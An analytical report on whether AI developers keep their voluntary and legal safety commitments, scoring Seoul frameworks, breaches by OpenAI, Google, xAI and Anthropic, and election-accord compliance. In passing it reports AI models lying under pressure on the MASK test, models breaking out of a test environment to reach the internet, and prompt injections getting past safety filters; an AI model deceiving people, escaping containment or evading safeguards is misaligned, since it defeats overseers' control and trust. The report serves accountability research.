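| Microsoft | May 2024 | Yes | Frontier Governance Framework, 2025 |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | No | June 2026 |
| Naver | May 2024 | Yes | AI Safety Framework, 2024 |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Yes | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 |
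| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | No | December 2025 |
| xAI | May 2024 | Yes | Frontier AI Framework, December 2025 |
| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | No | June 2026 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | No | December 2025 |
| Magic | February 2025 | Yes | AGI Readiness Policy |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | No | December 2025 |
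| Nvidia | February 2025 | Yes | Frontier AI Risk Assessment |

According to METR's summary, 16 companies agreed to the commitments, four joined later, and 12 of the 20 signatories, or 60 per cent, have published. The rate is 63 per cent (10 of 16) for the original signatories and 50 per cent (2 of 4) for those that joined later. Dividing 12 by 16 would give 75 per cent, which is too high because two of the 12 publishers, Magic and Nvidia, were not among the original 16.

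IBM and Samsung are the least certain entries. The safety group SaferAI names six signatories that have not published, and neither company is among them. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports eight non-publishers out of 20, which fits METR's list only if IBM and Samsung are the other two. If both turned out to have a qualifying document, the rate would be 70 per cent for all signatories and 75 per cent for the original 16.

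The sentence in which the signatories promise a framework makes no exceptions, and Naver, G42 and Cohere published frameworks even though few people would rank their models with those of OpenAI or Google. Companies without a framework, such as Samsung and Inflection, could still argue that they have no model advanced enough for the commitments to cover. Accepting this defence from all of them would remove them from the denominator and produce a rate of 100 per cent.

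All six members of the Frontier Model Forum have published a safety framework, compared with four of the other ten original signatories. Nine of the 11 American signatories have one, but none of the three Chinese signatories does, nor does Mistral, the only signatory from the European Union.

The most recent frameworks are weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises, because some companies now have a legal duty to publish. A California law, SB 53, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. xAI (2025) states that its December framework complies with this law. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. Mistral has signed the code, so it may have written a framework that only officials can read. That would not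 keep its Seoul promise to publish one.

### Who met the deadline

Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks in 2023, and Naver followed in 2024. Shortly before the Paris summit, Meta released its framework and Google released a new version of its own. Cohere's file is dated February 2025. The reference list gives only the year 2025 for Amazon, G42 and Microsoft, so it is unclear whether they were on time.

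The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, announced grades for the 16 original signatories on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline, and gave six of them an F. Six original signatories are also missing from METR's list. If they are the same six, the grades are indirect evidence that the other ten had all published something by 19 February.

One of the ten, xAI, had only a draft. Its final framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August 2025, more than six months after the deadline. Assuming the other nine were on time, the rate of timely publication is 63 per cent if the draft counts and 56 per cent if it doesn't. The lower figure seems fairer, because xAI was still free to change the substance of its draft, and did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's study of the twelve frameworks, reports that the final version dropped the draft's specific capability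 thresholds.

The four latecomers are harder to score because the UK government added them to the list on Friday 7 February and the summit began the following Monday (MLex, 2025). A company can't reasonably be expected to write a framework over a weekend, so the rate of timely publication is best limited to the original 16. Even with a grace period, MiniMax and 01.AI would still have been late, because neither had published a framework by December, ten months later.

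If the six Fs went to the six original signatories missing from METR's list, none of the companies that missed the deadline altogether had published by the end of 2025. The original group's publication rate would then have been the same in December as in February. Every company in the group that published would have had something ready for the summit, and only xAI would have published late in the strict sense.

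### Whether the frameworks contain what the companies promised

A company could meet the deadline with a document that leaves out much of what it had promised, such as thresholds for intolerable risk or a commitment to halt.

In its Seoul Commitment Tracker, the Midas Project assessed the 16 original signatories on five key components. It found that six (38 per cent) had publicly fulfilled all five. The other ten included Meta, xAI and Mistral. If the six companies graded F had no framework, then the remaining four of those ten, including Meta and xAI, had published incomplete ones.

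Even a complete framework earned no higher than a B−, the grade given to Anthropic. The Midas Project considered the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It was more positive about coverage, since many companies addressed serious misuse in biology and hacking, as well as models that act on their own or deceive their developers. The tracker's author warned readers not to take the grades too seriously, describing them as one opinionated view of how good the commitments were on paper and, where there was evidence, in practice. The count of missing components is therefore more useful here than the letter grades, although it also depends on how much detail the scorer required.

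METR's comparison offers a check on that count. METR did not score the frameworks against the Seoul text, but it recorded which of nine common elements each one contained, and several of these match what the signatories had promised:

| Element | Frameworks that contain it (of 12) | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
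| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 | none |

Six companies have all of these elements: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They also have the three elements that the table leaves out, which concern how often a company tests its models, whether the tests bring out a model's full abilities, and how the company updates its framework. All six are among the 16 original signatories, so the rate is again 38 per cent. For all 20 signatories it is 30 per cent.

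The match with the Midas Project's figure is partly a coincidence, because the two groups of companies are not the same. Meta passes on METR's list but failed on the Midas Project's. Meta revised its framework in July 2025, between the two assessments, which may explain the difference. The Midas Project may also have applied a stricter standard, since METR recorded only whether an element was present.

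The 38 per cent also depends on how a scorer reads "or" in the companies' commitment "not to develop or deploy" a model whose risks they can't contain. Amazon and xAI set conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development. If conditions for either are enough, both companies pass and the rate for the original signatories rises to 8 of 16, or 50 per cent. Requiring both seems closer to the purpose of the promise, because a dangerous model could be stolen or cause harm inside the company before deployment. The Seoul text also lets companies define thresholds by estimates of risk or by safeguards instead of capabilities, so Naver, Cohere or Nvidia might satisfy it in a way that METR's first row doesn't cover.

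Cohere's framework has the least in common with the others. It covers malicious uses such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. Cohere explicitly leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and models that replicate themselves, arguing that research on the likelihood of these dangers is still immature. It may be right about the research, but it had promised a framework focused on severe risks. Cohere therefore kept its promise by the first count but largely failed to keep it by this one.

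Some frameworks contain the promised parts but also exceptions that let the company avoid acting on them. Meta's February 2025 version limited its security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Google wrote that its adoption of its protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The Seoul text contains no exemption for measures that cost too much or that competitors don't take. A checklist counts these promises as present despite the exceptions.

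The rate has probably fallen since METR's comparison. Anthropic, Google and Meta have all replaced the policy versions METR read, and the Future of Life Institute says these three and OpenAI have weakened or voided their pause pledges. If those four no longer received credit for a promise to halt, only G42 and Microsoft would remain, which is 2 of 16 companies, or 13 per cent.

### How strong the written promises are

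SaferAI's study is the most detailed assessment of what the frameworks contain. Lily Stelling and her colleagues scored each of the twelve on 65 criteria, which makes 780 scores, and published a reason for every one. They took the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four dimensions with equal weight:

- Risk identification: how the company finds dangers, including ones nobody has thought of yet.
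- Risk analysis and evaluation: how much risk it will accept, and what measurements would show that a model has reached the limit.
- Risk treatment: what safeguards it will use, and how it will check that they work.
- Risk governance: who decides, who checks the decision and what the public learns.

The next table gives the overall scores beside the number of METR's nine elements that each framework contains.

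| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | SaferAI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The median score is 18 per cent. Six frameworks contain all nine elements, yet their scores range from 18 to 34 per cent, so the presence of a section on a subject is a poor guide to how much the company commits to in it. G42 ranks third, but the study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

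Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the highest score that any of the twelve companies achieved on each criterion and averaging these scores with the usual weights. The ceiling is 54 per cent, three times the median. No company has a framework this good, but one could write it by copying the best provision on each subject from its competitors, so the criteria are achievable at least up to that score. Some of the other 46 points may require methods that nobody has yet developed for AI, since the ceiling for risk analysis and evaluation is only 39 per cent. For governance, where companies can borrow from older industries, the ceiling is 75 per cent and the median only 20.

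Many of the criteria go beyond what the companies promised at Seoul, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company kept 18 per cent of its commitments. For example, the median score for having an executive in charge of risk is zero, but the signatories had agreed to assign roles and responsibilities, which a company can do without creating such a post.

The criteria on risk tolerance are much closer to the Seoul text, under which outsiders or the company should be able to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining the risk it would tolerate. Many use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how anyone would measure them. The Future of Life Institute found similar gaps in newer versions of the frameworks. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in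 damage, but doesn't clearly link its capability thresholds to particular tests. Meta gives numerical test thresholds for some hacking risks but none for chemical and biological ones. The Midas Project, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all found the frameworks too vague on this part of the promise.

The scores also don't show whether companies follow their frameworks, because Stelling and colleagues took the documents at face value. They mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing test results, but they did not count that breach in the scores. They also did not assess whether the promised measures would work, so a company could earn credit for a clear threshold set too high to catch a dangerous model in time.

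Some of the scores are also out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, but Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026.

### Whether companies have put their frameworks into practice

The signatories also promised to adhere to the processes they had set out and to be open about how they carry them out. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index includes a short entry on this for each of the nine companies it covers, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven of the nine had signed at Seoul. Their entries differ in several places from the previous edition's, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), and from the companies' own answers to the institute's 2026 survey:

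| Company | Late 2025 entry | June 2026 entry | Company's own answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
| Google | Published, implementation unclear | In progress | Fully implemented |
| Meta | Published, implementation unclear | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | In progress | In progress | In progress |
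| xAI | Substantially implemented | In progress | No response |
| Z.ai | Published, in progress | Not published | Not published yet |
| Mistral | Not in the index | Not published | No response |

Z.ai's apparent withdrawal of its framework between the two editions probably reflects an error in the earlier one. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* appeared in the same month as that edition and found that no Chinese signatory had published a framework. Z.ai told the institute in 2026 that it had no official framework yet. The change for xAI is also doubtful, because the institute's 2026 grading sheets still list xAI's August 2025 framework, not the one it released that December.

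Five of the seven signatories in the index (71 per cent) have published a framework. This is higher than the 60 per cent for all signatories because the index concentrates on leading developers. Two of the seven (29 per cent) have substantially implemented their frameworks according to the institute's entries, and three (43 per cent) have according to the companies.

Both implementation figures depend heavily on what companies report about themselves. Anthropic and Meta chose a survey option under which companies were asked to name the unfinished parts of their framework, but neither named any. Google told the institute that it had fully implemented all the measures required by its framework and by the risks it had detected, but Google itself runs many of the tests for those risks.

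## How often do developers break their own frameworks and one-off pledges?

Nobody appears to have calculated how often AI developers break the promises in their own safety frameworks. Watchdogs and journalists have documented several breaches and alleged breaches since 2025, but not the times the same companies kept the same promises. Two promises cover few enough releases to count. OpenAI published none of the risk tiers it had promised for its three major releases between May and mid-September 2026. xAI set a limit on how often its models may lie in a certain test, and two of four releases stayed within it.

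### What the trackers record

The Midas Project, the watchdog that graded the Seoul signatories, also runs a tracker called Watchtower. It follows changes to and violations of the major AI companies' safety policies, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Gallagher sorts recent cases into companies that evaded their rules (OpenAI and Google), ignored them (xAI) or changed them (Anthropic).

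The number of entries in such a tracker doesn't measure how many promises companies broke, because a policy change isn't a breach and may even make the policy stricter. A company that often revises several detailed policies also gives the tracker more to record than a company with none. Like ControlAI's list, Watchtower leaves out the promises that companies kept.

AI Lab Watch took the opposite approach and listed promises company by company on a commitments page. The page is not connected to the scorecard on the same site and does not record which promises the companies kept, so it is more useful for counting the promises made. AI Lab Watch asked readers to send in any that were missing and intended to keep the page up to date, but the site has not been maintained since September 2025, so the page omits everything the companies promised or withdrew in 2026.

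Combining the two trackers still wouldn't show the rate at which developers break their commitments, because neither lists the occasions when a recurring commitment comes due. A promise to test every new model, for example, comes due again with each model.

### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. According to the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, this was the first launch OpenAI treated as High capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Gallagher writes that this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards are meant to catch a model that deceives people, hides its abilities or otherwise works against its developers' intentions.

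OpenAI wrote in the introduction to the system card that it was "activating the associated safeguards". According to Gallagher, it acknowledged much later in the card that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI said the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant the misalignment safeguards only for models that can also work on their own over long periods, an ability it says it has no robust way to evaluate. It also told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws", including California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. Outside commentators Steven Adler and Zvi Mowshowitz read the framework and concluded that its wording was not ambiguous.

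OpenAI mainly argues that the promise did not apply, so a scorer can record a breach or leave the case out of the total, but can hardly record the promise as kept. A breach is the better-supported verdict, because OpenAI wrote the rule and excusing unclear wording would reward companies for writing unclearly. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but it chose to treat the model as if it had, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly described it as the first to reach that threshold.

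OpenAI says it can't reliably measure long-range autonomy. If the safeguards are due only when a model has that ability, outsiders can't show that they are due.

In July 2026, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards for large-scale internal use of its models (Fortune, 2026). A scorer would have to check every OpenAI model that reached the High level in cybersecurity, not just the one that started the dispute.

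### Google's updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, Google released an update to Deep Think, Gemini 3's mode for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google commits in its Frontier Safety Framework to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

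The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. After a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. The following week, Google launched Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that people had been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

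That inference is plausible, but it rests mainly on timing and test scores. The scores also compare the new Deep Think with the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro, not with the old Deep Think, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning the mode allows. And the commitment Gallagher quotes is to carry out evaluations, not to publish them, so Google kept it if the spokesperson's second answer is true.

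A scorer can say only that, on the day of release, there was no documentation that Google had kept its promise to evaluate. If Deep Think ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the documents arrived a week late. If it ran on the older model, the additional evaluations remain unpublished, as far as Gallagher reports. Neither case shows that Google broke the promise.

### xAI's late framework and its limit on lying

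xAI's lateness is easier to score. Gallagher describes the draft that xAI had ready for the Seoul deadline as largely placeholders, and the finished framework followed on 20 August 2025, so the right verdict is "kept late".

xAI's finished framework set "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" as a criterion for deployment. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that measures whether a model lies under pressure. The tester puts the model in a situation where lying would be useful and records its answer, then asks about the same matter in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief and explicitly contradicts it under pressure.

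Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), which gives a dishonesty rate of 71.9 per cent for the coding model. xAI wrote that this did "not currently pose serious concerns" because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But earlier in the card, xAI wrote that it ran the test because people could use the model for general chat. Gallagher adds that a model which carries out tasks by itself arguably poses a greater risk of loss of control than a chatbot does.

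*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post by AI Lab Watch's author, pointed out that xAI did not directly acknowledge violating its framework. xAI had not replied to the post when AI Lab Watch republished it about a week later.

xAI had a stronger defence available. At the end of the framework, it allows for cases where the benefits of "a particular modality and/or type of release" outweigh the risks that a benchmark has identified. Perhaps a coding model is such a type. But xAI did not invoke this clause in the model card, or even mention the limit. Its example in the framework is a release to trusted parties who would use a model for cyber defence, whereas Grok Code Fast 1 was available through partner companies and to xAI's business customers.

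This is the clearest breach of the group. xAI alone decides when the benefits are large enough to justify an exception, so if a scorer accepted an exception that xAI never claimed, the limit would be almost impossible to break.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pause development if a model reached a certain capability and a certain safeguard was not in place. Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment of any frontier AI company. In February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of the policy without the commitment to pause.

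Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, explained the change to TIME by saying that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped design the original policy, wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A model that crossed the capability threshold could have forced Anthropic into a commercially devastating slowdown while other companies kept building. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

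The critics Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies could and would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the new version as part of a trend among frontier companies. It concluded that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind had robust commitments against releasing AI systems they themselves assess as highly dangerous.

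The critics may well be right about the incentives, but the old promise counts as "withdrawn". Anthropic would have broken it only if a model had crossed a threshold before February 2026 and the company had neither added the safeguards nor paused, which Gallagher does not allege. A company that no longer promises to pause cannot break that promise, so in later counts its adherence rate for pausing is undefined rather than low.

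A scorer also has to decide which of Anthropic's documents to use. Shortly before SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. According to Gallagher, it defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's detailed policy was voluntary, so a count limited to the legally binding framework would include fewer promises, and they would be vaguer and easier to keep.

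### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

OpenAI wrote a separate document for the California law, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026. In it, OpenAI committed to assessing each new model in four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own precautions.

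By mid-September, OpenAI had made three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the three system cards assigns a tier in any category. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, pointed out that SB 53 lets companies choose their own rules but then requires them to follow those rules.

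OpenAI again answered that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under the Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. This partly overlaps with the newer document, but according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. The gap matters because OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a test environment and exploited security weaknesses to reach the internet.

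The verdict depends on whether OpenAI promised to publish the tiers or only to assign them. Forlini's article describes a commitment to publish the risk assessments. If that is right, OpenAI broke it with all three releases. If OpenAI promised only to assign the tiers, it may have done so internally, but no documentation shows that it did for any of the three releases. A scorer might also count the GPT-5.6 preview and the finished GPT-5.6 as one model, leaving two releases instead of three.

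The rate of documented fulfilment is zero whichever way the scorer decides. Forlini covers every major release since OpenAI published the framework, so the total number of releases to measure against is known, which is rare.

### OpenAI's pledge of computing power

Companies also make pledges outside their frameworks. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work on aligning AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the following four years.

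OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge is hard to score because only OpenAI knows how much computing power it had in July 2023 and how much has since gone to alignment. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the alignment team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and that the team's allocation never came near 20 per cent. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, wrote on leaving the company that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month and moved its work to other groups.

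These accounts are good evidence that the original team did not get what OpenAI had announced. They don't settle whether OpenAI broke the pledge, because the four years run until July 2027 and the company could count alignment work by other teams. The promised amount is also fixed, based on OpenAI's computing power in 2023. If the company now has ten times as much, that amount is 2 per cent of its current capacity. OpenAI might use that much on alignment without giving it any special priority.

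A register would list the pledge as not yet due, with no documented fulfilment and a strong warning from insiders. Scoring it in July 2027 will require figures that OpenAI has not published.

### Why the cases give no rate

The table sets out what a scorer would have to list to turn each case into a rate.

| Promise | Verdict on the known case | Denominator |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: misalignment safeguards | Breach, or not applicable on OpenAI's reading | Every model treated as High in cybersecurity |
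| Google: evaluations after major updates | Not documented at release | Every update with a material increase in performance |
| xAI: safety framework by February 2025 | Kept late | One |
| xAI: limit on MASK | Breach | Every model deployed while the limit applied |
| Anthropic: safeguards or a pause | Withdrawn | Every model that crossed a threshold before February 2026 |
| OpenAI: risk tiers | Breach, or not documented | Every new model since May 2026 |
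| OpenAI: 20 per cent of computing power | Not yet due | One |

The seven cases in this table are well known because something looked wrong, so the share that were breaches can't be used to estimate the breach rate among all promises that came due. The Deep Think case, for example, would look the same whether Google lapsed once in ten updates or once in two.

Collections of cases also make secretive companies look better. People know about xAI's 71.9 per cent because xAI published it. A developer that set no numerical limit, or never released its results, would not appear in the table.

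### Counting every release under xAI's limit

A scorer can avoid these problems by listing every release that a promise covered, whether or not anyone complained, and scoring each the same way. xAI's MASK limit suits this method because it has a numerical threshold, a starting date and a series of published results.

xAI included the limit in its framework of 20 August 2025 and kept it in the December 2025 replacement. It revised the framework again on 30 June 2026. Its next model was Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* treats the MASK result as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result". It makes sense to end the count at the June revision because xAI no longer presented the result as a limit after that.

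Five model cards from this period give MASK results:

| Version | Date of model card | Dishonesty rate | Below 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% | Yes |
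| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, modified test | Yes |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | 7 April 2026 | Not reported | Unknown |

The main count leaves out Grok 4 because xAI released the model before the limit existed. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) has the same date as the framework, but xAI had released the model in July without any safety report, according to Nolan's *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (2025).

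Four releases remain. Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20 stayed within the limit in every version with a result, while Grok Code Fast 1 and one version of Grok 4 Fast exceeded it. The rate is therefore 2 ÷ 4, or 50 per cent. Other reasonable rules give higher figures:

| Counting rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A release passes only if every tested version passes | 2 ÷ 4 | 50% |
| Count each version separately, with the unreported one as a failure | 4 ÷ 7 | 57% |
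| Count each version with a result on the original MASK | 3 ÷ 5 | 60% |
| Count each version with a result | 4 ÷ 6 | 67% |
| Do the same, but include Grok 4 | 5 ÷ 7 | 71% |
| Judge each release by its version with reasoning | 3 ÷ 4 | 75% |
| Count each version with a result, but exempt Grok Code Fast 1 | 4 ÷ 5 | 80% |

The first rule fits xAI's promise best because xAI made the limit a criterion for deployment. Deploying a version over the limit therefore breaks the promise, even if another version of the same model is within it.

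All these figures could easily change because they are based on only four releases, each worth 25 percentage points. Two more releases have yet to be scored: Grok 4.1 Fast, which appears in Microsoft's *Grok 4.1 Fast Non-Reasoning*, and Grok 4.3, which appears in Google Cloud's *xAI Grok models*. Assuming both came out before the June revision, the rate under the first rule would be 33 per cent if both exceeded the limit and 67 per cent if neither did.

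The count still includes a case that a list of complaints can miss. Gallagher discusses Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.1 but not Grok 4 Fast, which had a dishonesty rate of 63 per cent with reasoning turned off. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) notes that turning reasoning off raised dishonesty "by a noticeable margin" and advises developers who need truthful answers to leave it on, but does not mention that the rate was over xAI's limit.

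Gallagher also gives the 49 per cent for Grok 4.1 Thinking as an honesty rate just below the threshold. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives it as a dishonesty rate, so the model narrowly passed. On a test with 1,000 questions, chance could move a result of 49 per cent by about three points in either direction, so a second set of similar questions might have put the model over the threshold.

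### How xAI's choices affect the results

xAI runs these tests itself and decides how to run them. It tested Grok 4 with an instruction to be honest in its system prompt, the standing text that a developer puts before every conversation. Grok 4 Fast had no such instruction, although xAI had written in its framework a month earlier that it directly instructs its models not to deceive. When xAI added one in a separate test, dishonesty fell from 47 to 21 per cent with reasoning and from 63 to 54 per cent without it. The version without reasoning was therefore over the limit under both conditions.

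xAI has also changed the test. For Grok 4.20 it used a modified version of MASK, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) has no result for the multi-agent mode because the test interferes with the instructions to each agent. Grok 4.5 then scored 0.67 per cent on a variant called MASK-Rectified, which does not count an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. The fall from 27 per cent to less than 1 per cent can't be read simply as a gain in honesty, since the newer variant excludes answers that an older one might have counted as lies.

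Developers can also change results after publication. xAI published its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) on 12 August 2026 and corrected the MASK result five days later, according to the card's changelog. A scorer should therefore keep a dated copy of each card.

The framework's second numerical limit is much harder to score. xAI's models are supposed to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Of the four releases, only Grok 4.1 has a card with figures for such questions; for the other three, xAI described its filters without giving an error rate. Grok 4.1's filter missed 3 per cent of the biology questions and none of the chemistry questions, which is within the limit. When testers added prompt injections, instructions designed to get past safeguards, the filter missed 20 and 12 per cent. xAI doesn't specify in the framework whether the limit applies under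 attack, and the model may still refuse a question that the filter misses.

Documented fulfilment of this second limit is therefore 1 in 4, or 25 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for MASK. The other three results are missing, whereas both failures on MASK are results over the limit. These figures therefore don't show that xAI is more careful about lying than about weapons.

### How little outsiders check

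The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. According to Gallagher, the report also found that the frameworks' effectiveness is uncertain and that external assessments of compliance are still limited.

New laws have not yet closed this gap. Gallagher notes that no independent body settles disputes such as the one over GPT-5.3-Codex before a model goes on sale.

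Before releasing Grok 4.20, xAI gave independent evaluators an early version to audit for deception and scheming, but it included none of their findings in the system card. xAI also states in its framework that it regularly reviews its own adherence, and it lists these reviews among the information it "may publish". A published review from August 2025 would have shown whether xAI considered Grok Code Fast 1 a breach, an exception or a release that the limit did not cover.

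## Do different scorings agree on which types of commitment are kept?

The scorings agree on only some types of commitment. They agree that testing for dangers before release is weak, and two that cover many of the same companies agree that companies with image models mostly mark AI-generated images. Results on public reporting and safety research differ widely. Only Wang and colleagues have scored what companies do about model security, rather than what they promise in their frameworks.

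The other results come from a review of a 2024 accord on elections, from the AI Safety Index, and from two studies of what developers publish.

### The election accord of 2024

In February 2024, 27 companies signed an accord in Munich against AI-generated content that deceives voters. They included AI developers such as Google and OpenAI, platforms such as TikTok, and makers of chips and security software. Ten of them had also signed the White House list.

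That December, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, asked the signatories what they had done. It asked those that had also signed the White House commitments about both, but *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) rates them only on the accord. The ratings are therefore not a second scoring of the White House commitments, though several of the promises are similar.

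Companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, a progress page on the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center's own request. The reviewers rated each report on each of the eight commitments as met, partly met or not met, and kept the best of the three ratings. They took the companies at their word. The Brennan Center (2025) published every rating, which gives these totals:

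| Commitment | Companies it applied to | Fully met | At least partly met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance and related technology | 24 | 11 (46%) | 19 (79%) |
| Assessing models for election risks | 21 | 6 (29%) | 10 (48%) |
| Detecting deceptive content | 25 | 12 (48%) | 21 (84%) |
| Responding to deceptive content | 22 | 11 (50%) | 18 (82%) |
| Sharing across the industry | 27 | 9 (33%) | 18 (67%) |
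| Transparency to the public | 23 | 6 (26%) | 14 (61%) |
| Engaging civil society and experts | 27 | 10 (37%) | 20 (74%) |
| Educating the public | 27 | 10 (37%) | 14 (52%) |
| All | 196 | 75 (38%) | 134 (68%) |

With half credit for partly met commitments, the overall rate is 53 per cent, the same as the White House average. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wang and colleagues gave no credit for partial compliance.

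The Brennan Center could mark a commitment "not applicable", an option the White House scorers did not have. For example, it did not expect Arm, which designs processors, to have a policy on deceptive content. But it counted missing reports as failures. According to *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5 per cent of the Brennan Center's "not met" ratings across the three rounds went to companies that had filed no report. NetApp, a data storage company, and Zefr, an advertising technology company, never filed one and were rated "not met" on all eight commitments, although the senator's office had not contacted Zefr.

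### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index grades safety practices, and only one of its 37 indicators measures adherence to a set of commitments, those made in Seoul.

Each of the seven reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and the overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba | xAI | DeepSeek | Mistral | Average (of 4.3) |
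|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− | D+ | D | D | D | D− | D− | 1.6 |
| Current harms | B− | C | C | D− | C− | C− | F | D− | F | 1.3 |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C | C− | D− | D− | D | F | F | 1.2 |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D− | F | F | 1.0 |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− | D+ | F | D− | F | F | F | 1.0 |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F | F | 0.4 |

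The averages are recalculated from the letter grades and are therefore approximate.

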